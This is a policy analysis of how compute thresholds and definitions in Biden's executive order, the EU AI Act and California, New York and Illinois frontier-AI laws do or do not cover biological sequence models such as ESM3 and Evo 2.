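Epoch's count also allows a rough check of Heim and Koessler's worry that a low threshold would cover many developers. The 10^23 threshold initially covered about one model in a hundred. A threshold of 10^22 would have covered more than a dozen others, from both academic and industry laboratories. The number of covered models was likely to grow, because Epoch found that compute for biological sequence models had been increasing 8- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a series of models at 10^22 would reach 10^23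 in about a year.

Two prominent biological models passed the lower threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security put ESM3, released in June 2024, at about 10^24 operations. According to its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Evo 2 used 2.25 × 10^24 and was the largest biological model when the guide came out. The table compares these models with the order's two thresholds, regardless of whether the order could have bound their developers.

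| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the biological threshold of 10^23? | Above the general threshold of 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | No | No |
| Galactica-120B | More than 10^23 | Probably exempt, as mostly text | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| ESM3 | About 10^24 | Yes, if "primarily" sequence data | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes, but released after the revocation | No |

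Some of the questions were a poor fit even for models above the threshold. Asking who possesses the weights and how they protect them makes sense when a company keeps its model on its own servers, but means little once a laboratory has published the weights for anyone to copy. Epoch found that the vast majority of the biological models in its data were free to download.

Hopkins points out that one biological model may be harmless until somebody passes its output to another, so a red-team report on a single model can miss the danger. She suggests assessing risk before a biological model is developed instead of relying on a test before release. Section 4.2 did cover planned training, so officials could have asked questions at that stage.

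### Models that learn from text and sequences

The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Galactica-120B, a language model, was trained mostly on text but also on large databases of proteins and genes. Its training used more than 10^23 operations, but Epoch concluded that it was probably exempt because biological data made up only a minority of its training set. Another model in Epoch's data began as an ordinary language model that its developers then fine-tuned on instructions about proteins, so only the last phase of its training was biological.

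Epoch calculated how much of a much larger model's training data could be protein sequences. It estimated that about 7 billion sequences were known. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, that comes to 1.4 trillion tokens. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens, so every known protein sequence would make up only 14 per cent of its training data. The developer would not have had to report such a model, because it would not be primarily biological and would be well below 10^26 operations.

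Yet a model trained with 10^25 operations, 14 per cent of them on protein sequences, would have used 1.4 × 10^24 operations on those sequences alone, fourteen times the biological threshold. Epoch thought such models might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones that did have to be reported. That is a conjecture about capability, but the order's wording did allow a developer to avoid the lower threshold by adding text to the training data. A rule that counted the operations used on biological data, whatever their share of the total, would have prevented this.

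The order also left the meaning of "sequence data" unclear. Biohub's *ESM3* page describes a model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. Most people would call it a biological model, but the order did not say whether structures counted as sequence data, or whether to measure "primarily" by tokens, compute or something else.

### Commerce puts the biological threshold aside

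The Commerce Department could have settled these questions when it turned the order into a standing regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security began on 26 January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau did not say whether any of these companies built biological models.

The bureau published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024. Developers would have had to notify it every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

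The operative text of the proposal contained no biological threshold, so the developer of a biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have had no duty under the new rule. In the accompanying discussion, the bureau wrote that it would address biological models above 10^23 "in a separate survey". No public sign of that survey has emerged, but the government handles such surveys confidentially, so this is only weak evidence that it never went out.

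The order required "companies" to report but did not define the word, although universities build many biological models. The bureau's proposal would have defined it to include any organised group of persons, and mentioned academic institutions and research centres as possible examples. This made it clearer that a university could have to report, but the proposal left out the threshold most likely to affect universities.

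A month later the federal government issued a request for information, available through GovInfo, on managing the risks of chemical and biological models. It described the models by type rather than by compute, with examples such as protein design tools and autonomous experimental platforms, and included foundation models trained on chemical or biological data. This approach can include a small but worrying tool that a compute threshold would miss. It also covers many harmless tools, which is acceptable in a consultation but harder to justify in a reporting duty.

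### One threshold for both kinds of model

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a bill introduced in Congress that December, proposed much stronger powers than the executive order and a much higher threshold for biology. The bill (archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, users in the United States could access it, and it was either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs" relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities.

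Developers would have had to test a covered model for something close to uplift before releasing it, including before publishing its weights. A new office in the Commerce Department would then have been able to review the results and, with a power the executive order had given nobody, prohibit release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

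The definition of a biological model was better than the order's in that it depended on what a model was designed to produce, so a developer could not avoid it by adding text to the training data. But the threshold of 10^26 would have excluded every biological model in the table. Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much compute to reach it, and xTrimoPGLM about 170 times. Any general-purpose model above 10^26 was already covered, so the reference to biology added nothing at first.

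It might have mattered later, because at the growth rate Epoch measured, biological models would have closed the gap less than two years after Evo 2's release. But the compute used to train the largest biological models rose less than fourfold between xTrimoPGLM in mid-2023 and Evo 2 in February 2025, and at that slower pace they would take nearly five years to close the gap. Both projections are rough, though the second suggests that biological models would have stayed exempt for a long time. The Johns Hopkins center, however, thinks a very small number of them already pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and deserve federal evaluation, despite their smaller size.

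The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Congress would have had to pass those changes, whereas the order let the Secretary change the figures directly. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

### Revocation after fifteen months

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, while the reporting rule was still a proposal. Evo 2, the clearest American test of the lower threshold, came out the following month.

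The order's history does not show whether a low threshold for biological models makes anyone safer, because the order was in force too briefly, few models were above the threshold, and any reports are confidential. That history also gives little support to the fear that such a rule would drive research abroad, since a duty to report is much lighter than a licence or a ban. The drafting problems are better established, because they follow from the text and do not depend on how long the order lasted.

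The revocation left the underlying legal power in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security still conducts mandatory surveys under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so a president could probably ask developers of biological models for similar information without a new statute. Federal policy has since relied mainly on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, asks companies to share frontier models voluntarily for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's main focus as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

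## The EU AI Act: a general-purpose law that may miss biological models

The European Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 operations, but as a guide to which models count as general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many uses of AI and applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply models in the EU. Its text includes biological weapons among its concerns, but the relevant duties apply only to general-purpose models. A model that designs proteins may not be covered, because the Commission's test for general-purpose models includes the ability to generate language, images or video.

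### The route to systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in a variety of other systems. It does not specify how to measure generality, but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the binding articles) offers a rough guide. Under that guide, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of that data.

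Some general-purpose models also present "systemic risk", which places much heavier duties on their providers. This risk is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, and it could significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, security or society on a large scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level will change as models improve.

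The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can be due before training begins, because developers have to reserve the computation in advance. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A model with good filters is still classed as having systemic risk, though the filters help to meet the developer's duty to reduce that risk.

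The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025), the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act include a model's size, the quality of its training data and whether it works with biological sequences. The designation power could cover small but dangerous biological models, for which compute thresholds work badly, but only if they already count as general-purpose. A specialised model cannot be classed as having systemic risk under the Act, however dangerous it is.

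Providers of general-purpose models (the companies or bodies that put them on the market under their own names) must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including by deliberately trying to misuse it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These extra duties are the ones that could help prevent the model from being used for biological weapons. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

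### Biological risk in the Act and the Code of Practice

None of those duties mentions biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern about biology to Recital 110, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and refers to lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

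The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to assess and reduce the same four kinds of risk. Hopkins notes that it recognises that AI could make biological attacks more common and individual attacks far worse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which all make general-purpose models, are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report.

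Qureshi and colleagues treat the Code as a sign of what the legislators intended. It seems weak evidence, since outside experts wrote it after the Act had passed, for models that already had systemic risk. Recital 110 and the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII are better evidence, because they are in the Act. They show that legislators wanted biological capability to count when the Commission assesses a general-purpose model. It is much less clear whether they also meant to cover models that only do biology.

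### Models made for research

The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. Hopkins reads this exemption as too narrow to cover models with commercial applications, such as the largest version of the protein model ESM3, even though most users of protein models are presumably scientists.

The Act's definitions may also exclude some academic developers. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include a company offering a free download. But a university that publishes a protein model without any commercial activity might be outside the Act even if the model were general-purpose.

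An exemption based on the developer's purpose is poorly suited to biological risk, because once anyone can download a model, the laboratory's reason for making it does not limit what other people do with it. However, the exemption also spares a large amount of harmless academic work, and narrowing it would affect far more researchers than the few whose models might be dangerous.

### The language criterion

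The Act does not define generality, so the European Commission set out a practical test in guidelines published in July 2025. Under paragraph 17, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate either language, as text or audio, or images or video from text. Computer code counts as text. The Commission chose these abilities because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other modality (type of data, such as text or sound) "confers such a wide range of capabilities".

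Paragraph 20 allows exceptions to the test. A model that passes may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech. A model that fails may exceptionally count if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission gives several examples of models outside the definition, including ones trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or to model the weather and other physical systems, but none is a biological model.

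The European test treats mixed models almost the opposite way from the American executive order. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on proteins and genes, probably fell outside the order's biological threshold because most of its data was text. The European test would cover it because it generates text and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold, but the European test would not cover it unless the Commission accepted protein sequences as language. Adding text to a biological model could therefore remove it from the American rule and bring it under the European one.

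### ESM3 and the thresholds

Critics of the guidelines most often use the model ESM3 as a test case. A user supplies whatever is known about a protein, such as part of its sequence or some keywords about its function, and the model predicts the rest. The user can design new proteins by repeating this process.

The model comes in three sizes. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations of training compute to the smallest, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. For the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens of training data they report, the formula given earlier (6 × parameters × tokens) yields only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. To reach the published figure, the smallest version would have had to go through the data about 165 times, while the largest would have needed fewer than two and a half passes. Hopkins also gives 10^24 for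 the largest version.

The table compares the three versions with the EU thresholds. The figures for the small and medium versions are estimates from the formula, assuming one pass through the data.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Access | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Free to download | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Probably not | No |
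| Medium | 7 billion | Through the developer's servers | About 3.2 × 10^22 | Probably not | No |
| Large | 98 billion | Through the developer's servers | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their analysis on the small version, which an attacker could most easily copy and run. If the estimate is right, that version fails both the compute and language parts of the Commission's test. Dropping the language requirement would then cover the large version, which the developer keeps on its own servers behind safety filters, but not the small one, which anybody can download.

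The Commission's compute figure does not carry over well from text to proteins. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, which was meant to match the recital's guide. By the formula, a model of that size needs nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23. That is realistic for internet text, but all known protein sequences came to only about 1.4 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, so a protein model of the same size would have to train on all of them about twelve times. The small version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, so it meets the recital's guide on size but probably falls well short of the guidelines' compute figure.

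### Does the definition reach a protein model?

Qureshi and colleagues find the Act ambiguous. ESM3 can clearly be part of other systems, because other software and laboratory work can use its predictions. But the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose. Generating new sequences, predicting structures and annotating functions might be a wide range of distinct tasks or variations on one task, modelling proteins. The recital that suggests a threshold of a billion parameters favours including ESM3, but another gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples.

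In their view, the guidelines settle this doubt by leaving biological models out. They read "language" as human language because the Commission's reasons refer to speech and communication, and they think ESM3 closely resembles the models of physical systems that the guidelines exclude. They conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. The Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems don't seem to cover biological models either. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that those rules apply to areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to safety components in products like medical devices and lifts.

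Hopkins thinks the Commission could include such models without changing the test. The guidelines do not require the language to be human, and ESM3 generates sequences of amino acids whose order carries meaning, much as word order does in a sentence. This reading is possible but strained, because the Commission says a chess model does not generate language, even though chess moves also form meaningful sequences that players can write down. If any ordered string of symbols counted as language, the requirement would exclude very little.

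Her other argument, which relies on the exception in paragraph 20, is stronger. ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and handles several kinds of protein task, so it might count as exceptionally general despite failing the language test. Hopkins adds that biological models combine well, because one model's output can be another's input. That is a good reason to worry about them, but it is weak evidence of generality, because the Act treats suitability for use in other systems as a separate condition, which even a very narrow model can meet.

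### Four ways to close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3 regulated because they judge that it could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, from design to weaponisation. A tool can increase the danger without making any single step easy. If every step had an even chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would complete all seven about 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance at four of the steps to 60 per cent would double that to about 1.6 per cent.

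Nobody has measured whether ESM3 gives that much help, or any. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements from the model's documentation, and that their seven steps compress the practical difficulties of obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection. Their case for covering the model is therefore a precautionary one. They propose four remedies, which lawmakers and the Commission could combine:

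- The Commission could interpret generality broadly enough to include ESM3, then use its designation power to give the model systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines, by removing the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or recognising models that are general within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
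- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses or its proposed biotechnology law.

Designation is the fastest option, and Qureshi and colleagues prefer it combined with new guidelines. The Commission would have to depart from the test in its existing guidelines, although these do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. It would also need to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which have kept improving since ESM3 came out in 2024. A subjective rating of steps in an attack would probably not be enough to show this.

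Hopkins has a different objection to relying on individual decisions. The Commission might treat similar models differently, and a model that nobody brought to its attention would stay unregulated. She would prefer general guidance on which biological models count.

New guidelines alone, however, would have a limited effect. The large version of ESM3 would count as a general-purpose model, but it would not be presumed to have systemic risk, because its training used about a tenth of the threshold of 10^25 operations. Its provider would have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, but the Act would not require it to test whether the model could help design a weapon. The guidelines would do little for safety unless the Commission also designated such models as having systemic risk.

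Even if a model is designated, the rules might not cover modified versions of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Evo 2, the DNA model that researchers retrained on viruses its developers had left out, a third would be 7.5 × 10^23 operations. Further training on the genomes of 110 viruses would almost certainly use far less. The threshold spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to a model from these duties, but in biology, the data used in a modification may affect risk more than the amount of computation does.

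### The case for leaving biological models out

The Commission's reasons for regulating general-purpose models apply less well to a protein model. The Commission emphasises that many companies build products on a general-purpose model, often without knowing its limits, so they need information from its provider. It also wanted a test that developers could apply easily, because so many have to check whether the Act covers them. A protein model has fewer users, and most of them are specialists. Some of the basic duties would also serve little purpose. The Act requires a copyright policy because developers train models on large amounts of text, images and video that other people own, but copyright is a minor concern with protein sequences.

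The effect on research is a more serious concern. The obvious way to reduce the risk from a biological model is to restrict who can use it, which would end free downloads for the scientists who rely on them. The European Commission has already shown some concern for such research. After a public consultation, it raised the compute figure in its test for general-purpose models because several of the smaller models it had used as reference points were research-only models from academic groups or non-profits. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

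Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption would protect academic work. This is reassuring for a university group that publishes a modest model. But a company that releases one model openly and sells access to a larger one could not rely on the exemption, and might respond by closing both.

These objections apply mainly to classifying all biological models as general-purpose. They are much weaker against a power to designate a particular model when there is good evidence that it is dangerous, because every other developer would be unaffected. Of the four remedies, the one that best fits this distinction is amending the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose. That would also take the longest, and evidence about individual models, which the Commission would still need, remains scarce.

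Excluding biological models would be easier to defend if most of the danger came through chatbots, because the Act already covers large general-purpose models, including those that can act as agents and operate biological tools. If such a model has systemic risk, its provider must assess the biological dangers, and the Commission expects information about a model's tool use to affect how the model is classified.

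### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Later that month the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

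Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups. The first concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. Arab48 notes that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law.

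All these powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so they give the AI Office no obvious way to investigate a company whose only product is a protein model. The Commission has not named the companies it contacted, and it is not publicly known whether any of them develops biological models.

Reforms in 2026 left the gap open. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. In May the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 text. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had revised the language criterion, changed either compute threshold or designated a biological model. Rijo's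 *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) reports that the Commission also drafted procedural rules under which certain investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

A change of interpretation would not immediately affect the best-known biological models. Providers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. ESM3 came out in June 2024 and Evo 2 in February 2025, so the 2027 deadline could apply to both if the Commission decided that the Act covered them.

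## California, New York and Illinois: broad laws for the largest developers

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that went much further than the reporting duties in Biden's executive order. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) summarises the bill's requirements. Before training, developers would have had to set up safeguards, including a way to shut the whole model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill would also have required outside audits and created a state board that could update the bill's scope by regulation. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*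 adds that it would have applied to versions of a covered model that another company had spent $10 million or more developing or modifying.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it selected models by cost and size instead of by their actual risks. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

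Newsom was right that the bill left out small specialised models, including every biological model then in existence. But that was a reason to add a rule for them, and his veto left the large models without one as well. He insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", but his veto message cited no evidence about specialised models. A review by Peppin and colleagues that year found that little was available.

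His complaint about settings fits lending or hiring better than it fits weapons. A regulator can say in advance that a bank deciding on loans is a high-risk user, but somebody who wants help with a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot in an ordinary way, and the setting would not reveal the purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build unsafe systems, limits on how people use them cannot be enforced on the users or on the systems. This is too strong for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the company can watch for misuse, but it is about right for one that anybody can download.

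After the veto, Newsom commissioned the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the group's recommendations for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26, and with it the gap Newsom had complained about. But the crude threshold is easier to defend in SB 53 because the law's duties are much lighter and limited to disclosure.

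### How SB 53 decides who is covered

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and other material changes by the developer. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. It would be exempt if only the first run counted, as Heim and Koessler suggested.

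Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the duties that matter most for biology apply only to this group. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer must publish little more than its contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore train a model using more than 10^26 operations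 without having to publish anything about biological weapons.

The law covers biological risk through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

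Developers can ignore the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The scope of this exclusion is unclear. It would cover facts from a textbook but probably not advice on why a particular experiment failed. The Assembly committee similarly distinguishes a search engine that finds information from a model that combines it and guides the user.

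The law also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An AI agent that chose and operated a protein-design tool for a novice would presumably have contributed, so the agent's developer would have to consider the danger from the combination, even though the tool's author has no duties.

Under SB 53, each company sets its own threshold for how good a model must be at biology before the company has to act, and chooses its own safeguards. The state can penalise a company for failing to publish these thresholds and safeguards, for misleading the public or for breaking its own framework. A system card can serve as the required report. The law therefore gives some legal weight to assessments like Anthropic's, but the company decides what a threshold such as CB-2 means. This is close to what Wang and colleagues mean by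 rules that are broad but shallow.

### Why a biological model usually falls outside

A specialised model such as Evo 2 may not meet all three conditions for a foundation model, and failing any one of them would put it outside SB 53. Its training data, DNA from across the living world, was arguably broad. Its output is much harder to call general, because it works in DNA sequences and cannot draft a contract or answer a question in English. It can be adapted to many tasks within biology, but neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act says whether variety within one field is enough.

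Evo 2 would not be a frontier model even if a court generously accepted that it was a foundation model. Its training took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, about 2 per cent of the amount required.

Even if a biological model passed both tests, its developer would have few duties unless the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million. Most of the academic groups, non-profits and start-ups that build such models have far less. A large research university with a hospital may take in more, and Google, whose DeepMind unit built AlphaFold 3, takes in far more. Google has to comply with SB 53 for its largest chatbots, but not for AlphaFold, because AlphaFold is a specialized model that needed little compute.

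If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^24, the law would cover many more chatbots, but the breadth test would still exclude Evo 2. To cover biological models, legislators would have to change the definition of a foundation model or add a separate category for them.

Some of the evidence cited for the bill illustrates this gap. The Assembly committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI system to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The committee lists this among the risks of frontier models, but a drug-design system would probably fail the bill's breadth test. The committee's biological example does involve general-purpose models, but it is the early student exercise, which had no comparison group.

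Adapted versions of large models can also fall outside the law. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that downloaded an open frontier model and trained it further on virus genomes, using perhaps 10^22 operations, would not qualify. The original developer would keep its own duties but would have no control over the laboratory's copy. In New York, whose definitions are nearly the same, companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

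### What California cut from the bill

SB 53 was broader until its last weeks in the legislature. To meet opponents' objections, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They added the exclusion for public information and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone was harmed. They also dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, including outside testers a company might hire to look for biological dangers.

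None of these cuts removed specialised biological models, because the earlier version already applied only to foundation models. The change most relevant to biology was probably dropping a provision that would have let the Attorney General revise by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the California Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, and only a new statute can change them. This gives companies more certainty and keeps the decision with elected politicians, but a small model with a newly discovered dangerous ability would stay outside the law until both houses and the governor agreed on a bill.

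According to the Assembly committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it conditionally. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also approved of exempting smaller companies as "less likely to develop powerful models". That assumption is reasonable for chatbots, because few companies can afford to train the best ones, but unreliable in biology, where small groups have built some of the leading models.

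### Where New York and Illinois differ

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025 covered specialized models as well as general ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. A very large protein model would have counted, and its developer could not have released it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from the creation or use of a biological weapon.

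That version also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using a larger model or its outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the clause could have covered models trained with a twentieth of the compute otherwise required. It would have done little about biological models, because the larger model already had to be a frontier model.

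Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with language similar to California's and adopted its definition of covered models. The amendments removed the distillation clause and added the breadth test. This narrowed the law's future reach more than its present one, because no biological model was near 10^26. A biological model could eventually have become large enough for the 2025 text to cover it, but the final text excludes such a model at any size unless it also counts as general.

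Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. All three use a 10^26 compute threshold, as did the two earlier bills. The table shows where the five versions differ.

| Bill or law | Must the model be general? | Money test | Does it reach smaller models derived from a covered one? |
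|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | No | Training cost above $100 million | Yes, if modified for $10 million or more |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No | Compute cost above $100 million | Yes, if distilled for more than $5 million |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | No |
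| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | No |

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, along with Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium. The exemption changes little for now, because universities do not train models as large as those the act covers. It would matter a great deal if New York added a lower threshold for biology models, because many of their developers would be academics. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no such exemption.

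Illinois does more to check what companies publish. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first of the three states to require an annual independent audit, a provision California had removed. Under the engrossed text, audits start in 2028. An auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the Act, including its own framework, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. If a company promised to test whether its models help with biological weapons, the auditor will check whether it did. The auditor does not assess whether the company set its threshold in the right place, and the audit requirement does not extend the law to more models.

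Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever it is based, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

### Compute as a trigger

The 10^26 figure came from the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110. None of the three states adopted the order's lower threshold for biological models.

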